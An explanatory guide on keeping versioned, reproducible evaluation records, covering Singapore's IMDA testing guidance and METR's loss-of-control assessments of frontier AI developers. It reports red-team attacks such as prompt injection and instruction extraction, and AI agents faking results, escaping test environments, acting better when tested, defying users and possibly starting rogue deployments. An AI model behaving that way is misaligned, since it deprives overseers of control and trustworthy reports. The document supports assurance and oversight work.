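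The Starter Kit deals with the system itself. In version 1.0, from January 2026, IMDA explains how to test an application built on a large language model before its release. The company first chooses which risks to test and sets thresholds, then runs the tests and analyses the results. The kit covers five risks, which could affect the insurer's assistant in these ways:

- **Hallucination and inaccuracy:** the assistant tells a customer that a policy covers flood damage when it doesn't.
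- **Bias in decision making:** it recommends worse cover to people from certain groups.
- **Undesirable content:** it insults a customer or explains how to commit a crime.
- **Data leakage:** it reveals another customer's details.
- **Vulnerability to adversarial prompts:** a customer, or text hidden in a document the assistant reads, gets it to ignore its safety instructions.

IMDA does not expect every company to put equal effort into all five. A company lists how people will use the application, identifies the risks in each use, and concentrates on those that could hurt people, lead it to break the law or damage its reputation. CREX, a startup whose software produces carbon reports for hotels, decided that wrong emissions figures were its main risk. It also worried that someone might trick the system into reporting zero emissions.

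The insurer would probably rank data leakage near the top of its list of risks. IMDA recommends no ready-made benchmark for this risk, because what counts as sensitive depends on the data an application can reach. The insurer therefore has to write its own test cases, and another team can repeat the test only if the insurer keeps them.

Output testing treats the application as a black box. Testers send it messages and judge the responses, as the insurer did with its 100 attempts to extract customers' details. IMDA also tests whether the application still helps people who make legitimate requests. The insurer didn't test this, so an assistant that refused every request would have scored 100 in March.

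In component testing, testers examine the application's filters, its model, any knowledge base it searches, and its system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives). They can test a component alone, or remove it and see how the whole application changes. Suppose the insurer switched off its output filter and the score fell from 98 to 60. That would mean the model often leaks details and the filter usually catches them, so a change to either could expose customers' details.

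IMDA considers component tests useful even when an application's outputs score well, because the application can reach a correct answer through a faulty process, for instance after retrieving irrelevant documents. Testers also need to know whether a filter that missed an attack failed to recognise it at all or gave it a probability just below the cut-off for blocking. They can tell from the record only if it includes the filter's probabilities as well as its decisions.

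Benchmarks are easy to run again, but they usually consist of single messages, while a determined attacker might spread an attack over ten. They are also poor at finding rare failures. IMDA estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts for each category of risk. That is much too low. If failures occur independently, the chance of seeing at least one in 10,000 prompts is

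1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63.

Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts. The correction strengthens IMDA's case for adding red teaming, in which testers adapt their messages to the system's replies. Red teaming makes transcripts more important, because the conversations are improvised and a second team has no script to follow.

### Setting a threshold and changing it

IMDA lets each organisation choose its own thresholds, because a mistake by a poetry app matters less than one by a medical chatbot. It advises setting them before testing, so that nobody changes them to suit the results. For illegal content and high-stakes topics such as self-harm, it recommends allowing no failures on the benchmark. For other risks, a company can compare the application with human staff, similar products, the underlying model or its own previous version.

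Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default threshold of 95% safe responses, the same figure the insurer happened to choose. But GovTech, the government technology agency that developed Litmus, also expects an investigation after even one failure in a high-stakes case, whatever the overall score. The insurer's assistant scored 98, which means it failed to protect customers' details twice. If the insurer had accepted no such leaks, its assistant would have failed the March test.

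After testing, a company may tighten a threshold because the failures were worse than expected, or relax it because another safeguard would catch them. IMDA says such changes "must be evidence-based and documented", and that nobody should quietly change a threshold to get a pass. This is the firmest statement about records in the chapters on planning tests and analysing results. It covers only the decision to change a threshold, so a company could follow it by explaining in writing why 95 became 90, without saving anything else. The guide is voluntary, so the rule has no legal force, although a customer could make it binding by writing it into a contract.

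IMDA also suggests that, for an unfamiliar kind of application, a company can run a quick sample test and base its threshold on what it observes. This makes the rule easier to evade, because if the same cases then appear in the main test, the company has partly fitted its threshold to the results. The company should save the sample results and use new cases for the main test so that an auditor can rule this out.

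IMDA recommends checking that test results stay stable over several runs under similar conditions. If they vary a lot, it suggests rewriting the system prompt or lowering the model's temperature, a setting that affects how random its answers are. Either fix changes the system being tested, so the company must repeat the tests before it can make claims about the version it will release.

IMDA also recommends testing again when the model changes, which assumes that the company knows which model it has. In the chapter on analysing results, IMDA tells companies to collect and study examples of failures, but it does not tell them to log the model version or keep the other transcripts.

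### What Project Moonshot contributes to the record

A company can run many of these tests with Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit that IMDA launched and the AI Verify Foundation has developed further. It supports benchmarks and red teaming, and supplies sets of test questions with suitable ways to score the answers. For example, it pairs the AILuminate safety benchmark, from the industry group MLCommons, with the judge model LlamaGuard-2-8B, because this judge missed fewer unacceptable answers than the alternatives.

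Moonshot users can replace the judge model or rewrite its criteria, so two companies could run the same AILuminate questions and get scores that are not comparable. One might measure how often its application gives unacceptable answers, and the other how often it refuses to answer. The record therefore needs to include the judge model, its instructions and the version of the question set, as well as the name of the benchmark.

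The record of a benchmark run should include the prompts, responses and scores. IMDA's account of Moonshot focuses on choosing and scoring tests and doesn't set a format for what a company should save. Before relying on Moonshot for evidence, a company should run a few cases and check that the saved files include the complete responses, the score for each one and the date.

Even a perfect file from Moonshot would not show which model or filter produced a response, because the toolkit tests the application from outside. The insurer would have to add these details with the developer's help.

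### Agents: identities, logs and changes

Suppose the insurer now lets its assistant change customers' addresses and approve small refunds. This makes the assistant an agent, and the Starter Kit largely leaves agents to future versions. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June.

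After a wrong refund, an investigator needs to find out who or what approved it. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically. The organisation should link the identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and keep a central list of all its agents. It should also record whether an agent was acting independently or for a particular user. Users should generally not be able to give an agent more authority than they have, and "such delegations of authority should be clearly recorded".

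Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, applies this idea to its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that states which employee records the agent may access and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks any action outside those limits and logs the attempt. An investigator can then compare what the agent did with what the director authorised that month.

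An identity shows which agent acted, but the insurer could replace the agent's model and keep the identity, so the record needs a separate entry for the model version. IMDA also acknowledges that existing identity systems do not easily handle cases where one agent acts for several people with different permissions, or creates other agents to help it. Even if the company follows all of this advice, some logs may not show who was responsible.

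Testing an agent means checking its actions as well as its final answer. IMDA suggests testing whether the agent completes the task, follows company policy, asks for human approval when it should, and calls the right tools with the right inputs in the right order. If the insurer's agent told a customer that a refund was on its way without calling the payment system, a transcript of the conversation alone would make this look like a success. IMDA also recommends repeated tests in realistic conditions, and tests of several agents together, since some faults appear only when agents interact.

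Google and three Singapore government bodies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. One agent ran safety tests on chatbots. It handled different languages and formats well but had trouble reproducing long responses accurately because it worked from screenshots. A company that uses an agent as a tester should therefore save the chatbot's responses directly instead of relying on the agent's copy.

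In another trial, agents helped people apply for social assistance and often included personal details that the application didn't need. The testers' logs of the agents' reasoning showed that the agents sometimes considered these details relevant and sometimes assumed they had to include everything. Developers could use this information to write better instructions. However, IMDA warns elsewhere in the framework that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. An auditor should look at the tool calls and their effects for evidence of what an agent did.

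IMDA recommends that organisations log an agent's behaviour once it is in use, giving priority to risky actions such as payments and database updates. Its closest thing to a record-keeping rule is that organisations should "maintain complete audit trails" by ensuring that nobody can delete failures or problematic sequences of actions. This protects the evidence an investigator most needs, but an evaluation record also has to include successes, because failures alone cannot show how often the agent fails. If the insurer kept the logs of 12 wrong refunds and deleted the rest, nobody could tell whether the agent had handled 200 requests or 20,000.

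IMDA advises organisations to "implement change management and version control processes" throughout an agent's life, because a small change to one agent can affect others that depend on it. In its detailed advice on managing changes, IMDA says an organisation should decide which events trigger a review, such as a model update, a modified tool, worse performance or a new regulation. The organisation can match the review to the risk, with a light review for a refined prompt and a full one for a new model. The framework does not list the components that need version control, or tell organisations to state which versions a test result applies to.

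The agent framework's light treatment of prompts seems to conflict with the Starter Kit, in which IMDA advises rerunning the full set of tests after a change to the system prompt, because fixing one kind of failure can cause another. A company can follow both by simplifying the approval of a new prompt but still running all the tests. A company that read only the agent framework might skip the tests.

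For agents from outside suppliers, IMDA suggests asking for logs of tool calls and setting out each side's obligations in the contract. It also describes a system of agents that drafts reports at PwC Singapore, a professional services firm. The team that built the system watches for changes to the models, so the employees who use it don't have to. The insurer could give one of its teams the same job if the developer announced its updates.

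### Accredited testers and a proposed international standard

An insurer without the skills to run these tests can hire a testing firm. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* is meant to help it choose one. The programme is for firms that test generative AI applications as a service, not those that only sell a testing product. Assessors look at a firm's technical competence, track record, finances and capacity, and expect it to commit to doing business in Singapore. Applicants pay no fee, and accredited firms have to apply for renewal after 12 months.

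AI Verify Foundation states that accreditation does not guarantee that a system tested by an accredited firm is safe. The firm assesses an agreed set of risks at the time of the test. Its assessment does not cover later updates, new kinds of risk, differences in how a customer deploys the system, or problems that arise from connecting it to other companies' systems. The customer is still responsible for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

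The programme's closest requirement on records is that a firm must show it can carry out assessments "supported by clear evidence and reasonable proof of findings". The Foundation also calls rigorous documentation central to accreditation. Neither statement covers how long a firm should keep its transcripts or whether another firm should be able to repeat its tests. A customer who wants a set retention period or repeatable tests should put that in the contract.

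The Foundation expected to open the programme in the third quarter of 2026. At the end of August it was still inviting expressions of interest, and its programme page listed no accredited firms. If a firm advertises this accreditation, it is worth asking the Foundation to confirm the accreditation, its date and the services it covers.

The Foundation also has some stake in the success of the firms it will assess. It plans to introduce accredited firms to potential customers, and IMDA lists Resaro, a company that tests AI systems, among the Foundation's premier members. If Resaro applied for accreditation, the Foundation would be assessing one of its own members. That is a good reason for the Foundation to publish who makes accreditation decisions and on what grounds, though it is not evidence of bias.

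The proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8 could give testers in different countries a common reference. It would join the series that includes the 2025 specification adapting software-testing templates to AI. Its wording may change as experts draft it and national bodies vote on it, and ISO's public catalogue lists its current stage. Until it is published, a supplier that claims to follow it can only mean a draft, so a customer should ask for the draft's date and a copy of the relevant requirements.

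### The Assurance Pilot and the Sandbox

Before issuing the Starter Kit, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation tried independent testing on real products. Their Global AI Assurance Pilot matched 17 deployers of generative AI applications with 16 testing firms. Seventeen applications are too few to show how often deployed systems fail, but the cases are useful examples of test methods.

CheckMate is a volunteer-run WhatsApp service that uses an AI agent to check suspected scams and false claims. Advai, a British testing firm, first attacked it with prompts from public benchmarks, including 300 from a set called PINT and 100 from another called BIPIA. It then used 386 prompts that people wrote for the test, with techniques such as roleplay, doctored content and the subtle wording of real scams. Automated classifiers, a judge model and human experts reviewed the responses.

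The test led to the conclusion that custom prompts were essential for finding weaknesses specific to CheckMate. This is plausible, since a general benchmark contains few WhatsApp scams. But IMDA's summary does not give separate success rates for the public and custom prompts, so it is hard to tell how much the custom prompts added. Those figures would be especially helpful because Advai sells adversarial testing and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

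In another case, Prism Eval tested AskMax, the customer-service chatbot of Singapore's Changi Airport, with an adaptive tool that writes an attack and then uses the chatbot's reply to improve it. The test looked for six kinds of bad behaviour, from spreading misinformation to encouraging violence. Such a test can be hard to repeat. A second run would probably send different prompts, because each one depends on the chatbot's previous replies. Prism Eval has made the tool open source, so another team could use the same method. To check the original result, the team would also need the transcripts, the tool's version and settings, and the judge model that scored the replies.

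The later Global AI Assurance Sandbox includes a test similar to the insurer's problem. City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, has an internal system of agents that answers questions about its business. The company wanted to know whether users could get information they had no right to see. IMDA describes how Knovel Engineering, an AI consultancy, tested this with seven user accounts and four areas of the business.

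Knovel logged in with restricted accounts and gradually steered conversations towards forbidden subjects. For example, a user with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. Knovel then compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received. A language model can invent a revenue figure, so a match with the authorised answer is much stronger evidence of a real leak than the figure alone. Knovel also gave the system partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would correct them or fill in the gaps.

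The insurer could copy this design with accounts for invented customers. Its record would need to list each account's permissions at the time of the test. Otherwise an auditor could not tell whether the assistant had leaked a customer's details or shown them to an account entitled to see them.

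## Preparing evidence for an assessment by METR

Singapore's accreditation programme is for firms that test finished applications, such as the insurer's assistant. METR works mainly with frontier developers and studies dangers that can arise inside those companies before they release a model. The insurer would have little reason to contact METR, but the developer of the model its assistant uses might.

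Developers work with METR voluntarily, under agreements that set what METR can see and what it may publish. The best guide to preparing evidence is what METR requested in earlier assessments and what it found missing.

### How METR's role has changed

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is mainly concerned with loss of control, the danger that advanced AI systems pursue goals nobody intended and people can no longer stop them. Donations pay for most of METR's work, with donors including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR also earns a little from advising the European AI Office on methods for assessing loss of control. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months.

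METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does accept large amounts of free tokens for using the companies' models. Refusing this money removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies for access.

In its early statement on its auditing role, METR said that its work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be considered an audit. It had tested the models under nondisclosure agreements, with too little access for a proper evaluation, and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR could test without the developers' involvement because the model files are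 public.

METR has since moved from assessing single models to assessing whole companies. It argued in January 2025 that testing before release is not enough, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. In its *Progress Report* (2025), published that autumn, METR set a goal of assessing near-term loss-of-control risk across the industry. In October 2026 Anthropic went further than earlier arrangements, announcing "employee-like access" for a METR team that would publish the results of its risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic explained that it could not itself publish everything relevant to safety, because some of that information would help malicious actors or competitors.

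These assessments still differ from audits in the ISO/IEC sense, which check something against requirements set beforehand. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving personal views, doubts that such audits are possible yet for loss of control. Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might undermine human control. Cotra therefore recommends that outside investigators focus on producing evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as they can.

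If Cotra is right, a developer preparing for a METR assessment needs more than a completed form. It needs raw records that investigators can use to answer questions nobody has thought of yet. For example, an investigator who later wonders whether the model recognised that it was being tested will need the transcripts, not just a summary score that might satisfy a checklist.

### METR's three questions about loss of control

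METR proposes working with developers to answer three questions about their internal use of AI. The first is about alignment, or whether an AI system's goals match what its developer intended. METR wants to analyse the developer's internal incidents and find out whether training may be hiding signs of something worse. The second is about control, or whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them. The third is how much AI is speeding up the company's progress in building more capable AI.

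The alignment question requires unusual records. If a model writes in its reasoning that it will fake a test result, and the developer trains it to stop writing such things, later transcripts will look clean, but perhaps only because the model now omits such plans. An assessor can investigate this only if the developer kept the early transcript and recorded the change in training.

The middle column of this table lists evidence that METR asked for or used in its assessments between 2025 and 2026. The last column lists suggested records that would make such evidence easier to check.

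| METR's question | Evidence from earlier assessments | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment:** what do internal incidents show, and could training be hiding worse problems? | Signs of a "deceptive AI persona" in early snapshots of a model, and what the developer did about them; training pressure that might make written reasoning less revealing | A dated incident log with the model snapshot, the full transcript and any later training changes |
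| **Control:** could internal agents get away with serious harm? | How the company checked the accuracy of its monitors; how it used and monitored AI internally | A dated list of agents, permissions and monitors; the cases used to test each monitor, including those it missed |
| **Acceleration:** how much is AI speeding up AI development? | Benchmark scores for released and unreleased models; training compute; headcount; AI usage; staff surveys and interviews | Scores linked to model versions and dates; original survey answers; a fixed definition of each measure |

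METR has published nearly the same page under another title, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, with the same three questions but some different wording. A developer that claims to follow METR's approach should save a dated copy of the page it used.

### The Frontier Risk Report, step by step

METR tried out company-wide assessment in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March. METR followed these steps:

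1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.
2. Each company also supplied non-public information about what these models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its models were improving.
3. METR tested the internal models and some public ones, and combined the results with the companies' information and published research.
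4. METR wrote a private report for each company.
5. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
6. METR sent the companies a draft of the public report a week before publication. It made small corrections and additions in response to comments, but the companies had no right to approve the report.

METR sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the companies' agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would stop them). It was concerned about a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small one but lacked the means to make it highly robust against the company's countermeasures. It expected this to change substantially within months, so the finding may no longer apply to these companies.

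To take part in such an exercise, a developer must be able to reconstruct the state of the whole company on a given date. If it replaced its main internal model on 1 March and tightened its monitoring on 8 March, any test result or incident from the four weeks would mean little without a record of which model and monitor were in place at the time. The developer can't rely on release dates for this, because it might never release the model to the public.

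Sharing unreleased models also carries a risk of leaks. METR (2026) sorts confidential information into six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename. A developer should keep a list that links each codename to an exact model version, or it may not be able to tell which model its records describe once the people involved have left.

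In August METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credit. Later, attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. A developer should log what it sends to any evaluator, so that it knows what it might have lost if an attack on the evaluator succeeds.

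### What METR says its own procedure could not do

METR disclosed limits of the pilot, some of which affect how far outsiders can rely on the findings. Any company could have left silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. The public report names four participants, but readers can't tell whether another company started and withdrew. A company with alarming results would have had more reason to leave, so the report could give too favourable a picture of the industry.

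Participants could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a decision it calls a "subjective judgment call". It removed some interesting supporting details without telling readers. METR states in its summary that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgment of what is important.

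METR also acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the pilot's design and some decisions during it. For example, METR set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Omitting a weak claim is normal editing, but an outsider can't tell whether METR dropped a claim for lack of evidence or out of tact. METR stands by its conclusions despite all these compromises. Its *Progress Report* (2026) calls the work the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risks so far. That may be right, but METR says in the report itself that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability and that later assessments should have clearer disclosure standards.

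If a company keeps the private report it received from METR, its list of approved disclosures and its reason for refusing any other disclosure, a regulator or a later assessor could check whether the refusals had hidden something important. The public would still not see these records.

### The 2025 pilot review and its assurance checklist

METR has also reviewed risk reports that Anthropic wrote about its own models. The first covered sabotage, which Anthropic defines as autonomous action by a misaligned model that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low.

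METR received unredacted drafts, a critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team and sample data from earlier alignment tests. It also asked Anthropic to confirm, in an "assurance checklist", assumptions that METR expected to rely on. It then asked for more detail about several answers, including how Anthropic had calculated the difference in computing power between models and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's responses.

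The value of a checklist of this kind depends on the evidence behind each answer. METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's claims on good faith, and that its methods would not hold up against a developer determined to game the review. If a developer attaches the relevant log or calculation to each answer at the time, a later assessor can check it.

An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic addressed some of the criticisms, partly by revising its report, while METR added some new issues. The totals don't show whether a criticism disappeared because Anthropic produced new evidence or because it weakened a claim. Keeping the drafts, with a short reason for each change, would make this clear.

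METR also assessed the scope of Anthropic's redactions, the reasons for them, whether they balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions reasonable and noted that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred in the text. Marking redactions this way is good practice for anyone who shares a record, because readers can see which claims have lost part of their support.

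The record of METR's own evaluation of GPT-5 was less clear on this point. In reply to a question, Sato said that METR had redacted details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato added that none of this had changed METR's conclusions. The model's exact name was easier to find in OpenAI's system card than in METR's report.

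### Claude Opus 4.6: two reviews for two versions

In March 2026 METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. One covers the version dated 11 February and the other the version dated 3 March. METR recommends reading the first review because it describes the report as Anthropic originally submitted it.

METR expected the public version to resemble the March text in content but not necessarily in wording. Readers might therefore have a third text that exactly matches neither of the reviewed versions. METR promised to update its review if the differences affected its opinion, but readers have to rely on METR to notice them. Anthropic could publish a hash of each version and a list of changes so that readers could see which text METR had examined.

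METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about how much the alignment tests could detect. The model may behave better when it recognises a test, and METR had noticed some minor misbehaviour that the tests missed. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

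Public use provided evidence that did not exist when Anthropic wrote its report on 11 February. A record of an assessment should therefore give both the date of the version of the claims and the date of the last evidence the assessor considered. If the record gives only the first date, a reader might think that METR's confidence was based entirely on Anthropic's tests.

### A sound conclusion with inadequate evidence

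In May 2026, METR reviewed the claim in Anthropic's February Risk Report that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the claim but found that the report's evidence did not establish it. It was persuaded partly by its own tests and partly by the lack of public reports of the model automating research in any key field.

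Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because its models scored too well on most of its older tests for the results to be informative. The central question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several faults in the survey and in Anthropic's use of it.

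The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would both have chosen it, so even a unanimous result could still have left a substantial chance that the model could do the job. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never answered the question directly. An accurate summary would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one had not answered. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to suspect strong pressure, but noted that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form.

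Anthropic also told the participants that the survey was a main input to ruling the capability in or out, and labelled the key table as covering abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might encourage low estimates.

A survey is a test of opinion, and its record should be as complete as the record of a benchmark. In this case it would include:

- the exact questions, headings and possible answers;
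- each person's first answer, later answer and reason for changing it;
- the follow-up messages, including those to people whose answers didn't change;
- how much access each person had to the model, and for how long.

METR had asked for a better description of the participants' access. The other items would have let METR check the count and the follow-up independently.

METR's review shows that even a cooperative assessment can move slowly. METR began on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and shared two finished versions on 27 April. It published them on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

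The original version of METR's review covers the report as it stood on 27 April, while the updated version takes account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make later. In the original, METR found a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence, namely the miscounted survey response, but in the updated version it had no issue with the presentation. A quotation of METR's verdict is therefore ambiguous unless it identifies the version.

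### Access, vetoes and redactions

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the May review, though METR hoped to limit that power to redactions in future. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of an October review of the misalignment section of its August 2026 Risk Report, but it made no redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe the October review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had agreed to do this review before Anthropic announced the new arrangements for access.

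METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic was far larger. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR team spent 12 August to 29 October at the company, doing the work of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

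In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR stated that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions freely and had the right to say whether they depended on hidden material. It also listed which important evidence it could discuss and which it could not.

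| METR's work | Main evidence | Companies' control over publication | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of research risks, May 2026 | Risk Report, non-public supplement and written answers | Veto and redaction | None |
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Internal models, their reasoning and company information | Approval of non-public details, but not of the report | Some, with a note only if METR thought them highly relevant |
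| Review of misalignment risks, October 2026 | Internal version of the Risk Report | Veto and redaction | None |
| Assessment of acceleration, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

For the two reviews without redactions, Anthropic held a veto and METR saw less. The lack of redactions is therefore weak evidence of openness, because an assessor who sees less confidential information has less to redact. The November assessment gave the public less to check but probably rested on much better evidence.

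### How the redactions affect METR's estimate

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

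That interval understates the uncertainty, because the estimate also depends on choices in the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR has two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

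To choose between these explanations, another team would need each model's score, date and version, and the settings for each test. It would also need METR's analysis code to see which choices moved the result from 1.9 to 1.1. If some of the inputs are secret, outsiders can't repeat the calculation, though they can still discuss the method.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. A faster rise in scores doesn't show what caused it, so this estimate needs other kinds of evidence. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic should therefore keep the underlying evidence so that a later assessor can draw different conclusions from it.

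METR also compared the private and public versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described AI as speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered an overall speed-up above two plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 for one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

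The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close the estimate was to the limit. Anthropic could have published a range, which would have shown this without revealing technical secrets. A company that prepares a public summary should also keep a list of how it differs from the private report, including any change in how certain the wording is.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also from 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. To settle such a dispute, an assessor needs to know how the company defined the threshold at the time, which models it had on that date and what it knew about them. If the company later rewrites the definition, it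 should keep the old one.

### Incidents, disclosures and company promises

In June 2025 METR published a note on what companies should share about the risks of frontier models. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, an AI-written summary, describes a call for more information about training and internal abilities, even for models that the public can't use. It also mentions that companies might avoid looking for risks they would have to disclose, and that competitors might learn from the disclosures. To address these drawbacks, METR suggested sharing sensitive information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

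Such an arrangement protects secrets but does little about the first drawback, because a company that never tests for a danger has nothing to disclose. To show that it didn't deliberately ignore the danger, the company would have to record which tests it considered and why it rejected some of them.

METR also publishes a summary of the common elements of companies' safety policies, including promises to evaluate and reduce severe risks. It last updated the summary in December 2025. The summary doesn't add any duties, but a developer can use it to compare its policy with those of its rivals and decide what evidence would show that it kept each promise. Some of these promises may be legally enforceable for a large developer subject to California's SB 53.

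METR's July 2026 proposal affects records more directly. It followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

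METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. A normal incident report, with a timeline and a list of repairs, would not allow this. Before retraining or deleting a model, the company would have to save the exact snapshot, its instructions, tools and permissions, and the state of the systems it acted on. The company would also have to store the logs where the agent can't change them, since METR has warned that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour.

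Running the same snapshot again might not reproduce the incident, because outputs vary and websites change. But investigators could run it many times and see how often it does something similar. They could also change one instruction at a time to find out which ones matter. If the company has only a newer version, a harmless result might mean that newer training fixed the problem or that the original behaviour was rare.

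METR investigated the Hugging Face incident and published a report in August 2026. Cotra writes that METR included an appendix on its methods but did not share its prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader can interpret the evidence about as well as METR can. That may be true of the evidence METR published, but without the prompts and code, another team could not repeat the analysis exactly or easily find an error in them.

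### Does METR demand versioned, reproducible records?

METR can't demand records from a company that is free to refuse an assessment. It can request them, criticise a case that lacks support and decline to endorse a conclusion. This gives a company that wants METR's agreement an incentive to provide records, but it doesn't impose requirements like those in Annex IV of the EU's AI Act.

METR comes closest to mentioning reproducibility in the Frontier Risk Report, where it describes the pilot as a step towards "a replicable model for third party risk assessment". "Replicable" here means that METR or another organisation could carry out a similar exercise again, not that another team should be able to repeat a particular test from the files and get a similar result.

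METR calls in the same report for "clearer standards for what should be disclosed to the assessor and the public", but does not say there that those standards should cover model versions, transcripts or settings. Cotra, in a personal capacity, goes further and calls for investigators "publicly sharing as much of the empirical evidence underlying their conclusions as possible". An outsider should then be able to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, though this falls short of repeating the test.

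The evidence that METR wants versioned records comes more from its practice. It linked its reviews of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report to two dated texts, and kept its original criticism of the February Risk Report available after preparing an updated version. Sato agreed that METR should have named the version of GPT-5 it tested. These practices don't show that METR requires versioned, reproducible records.

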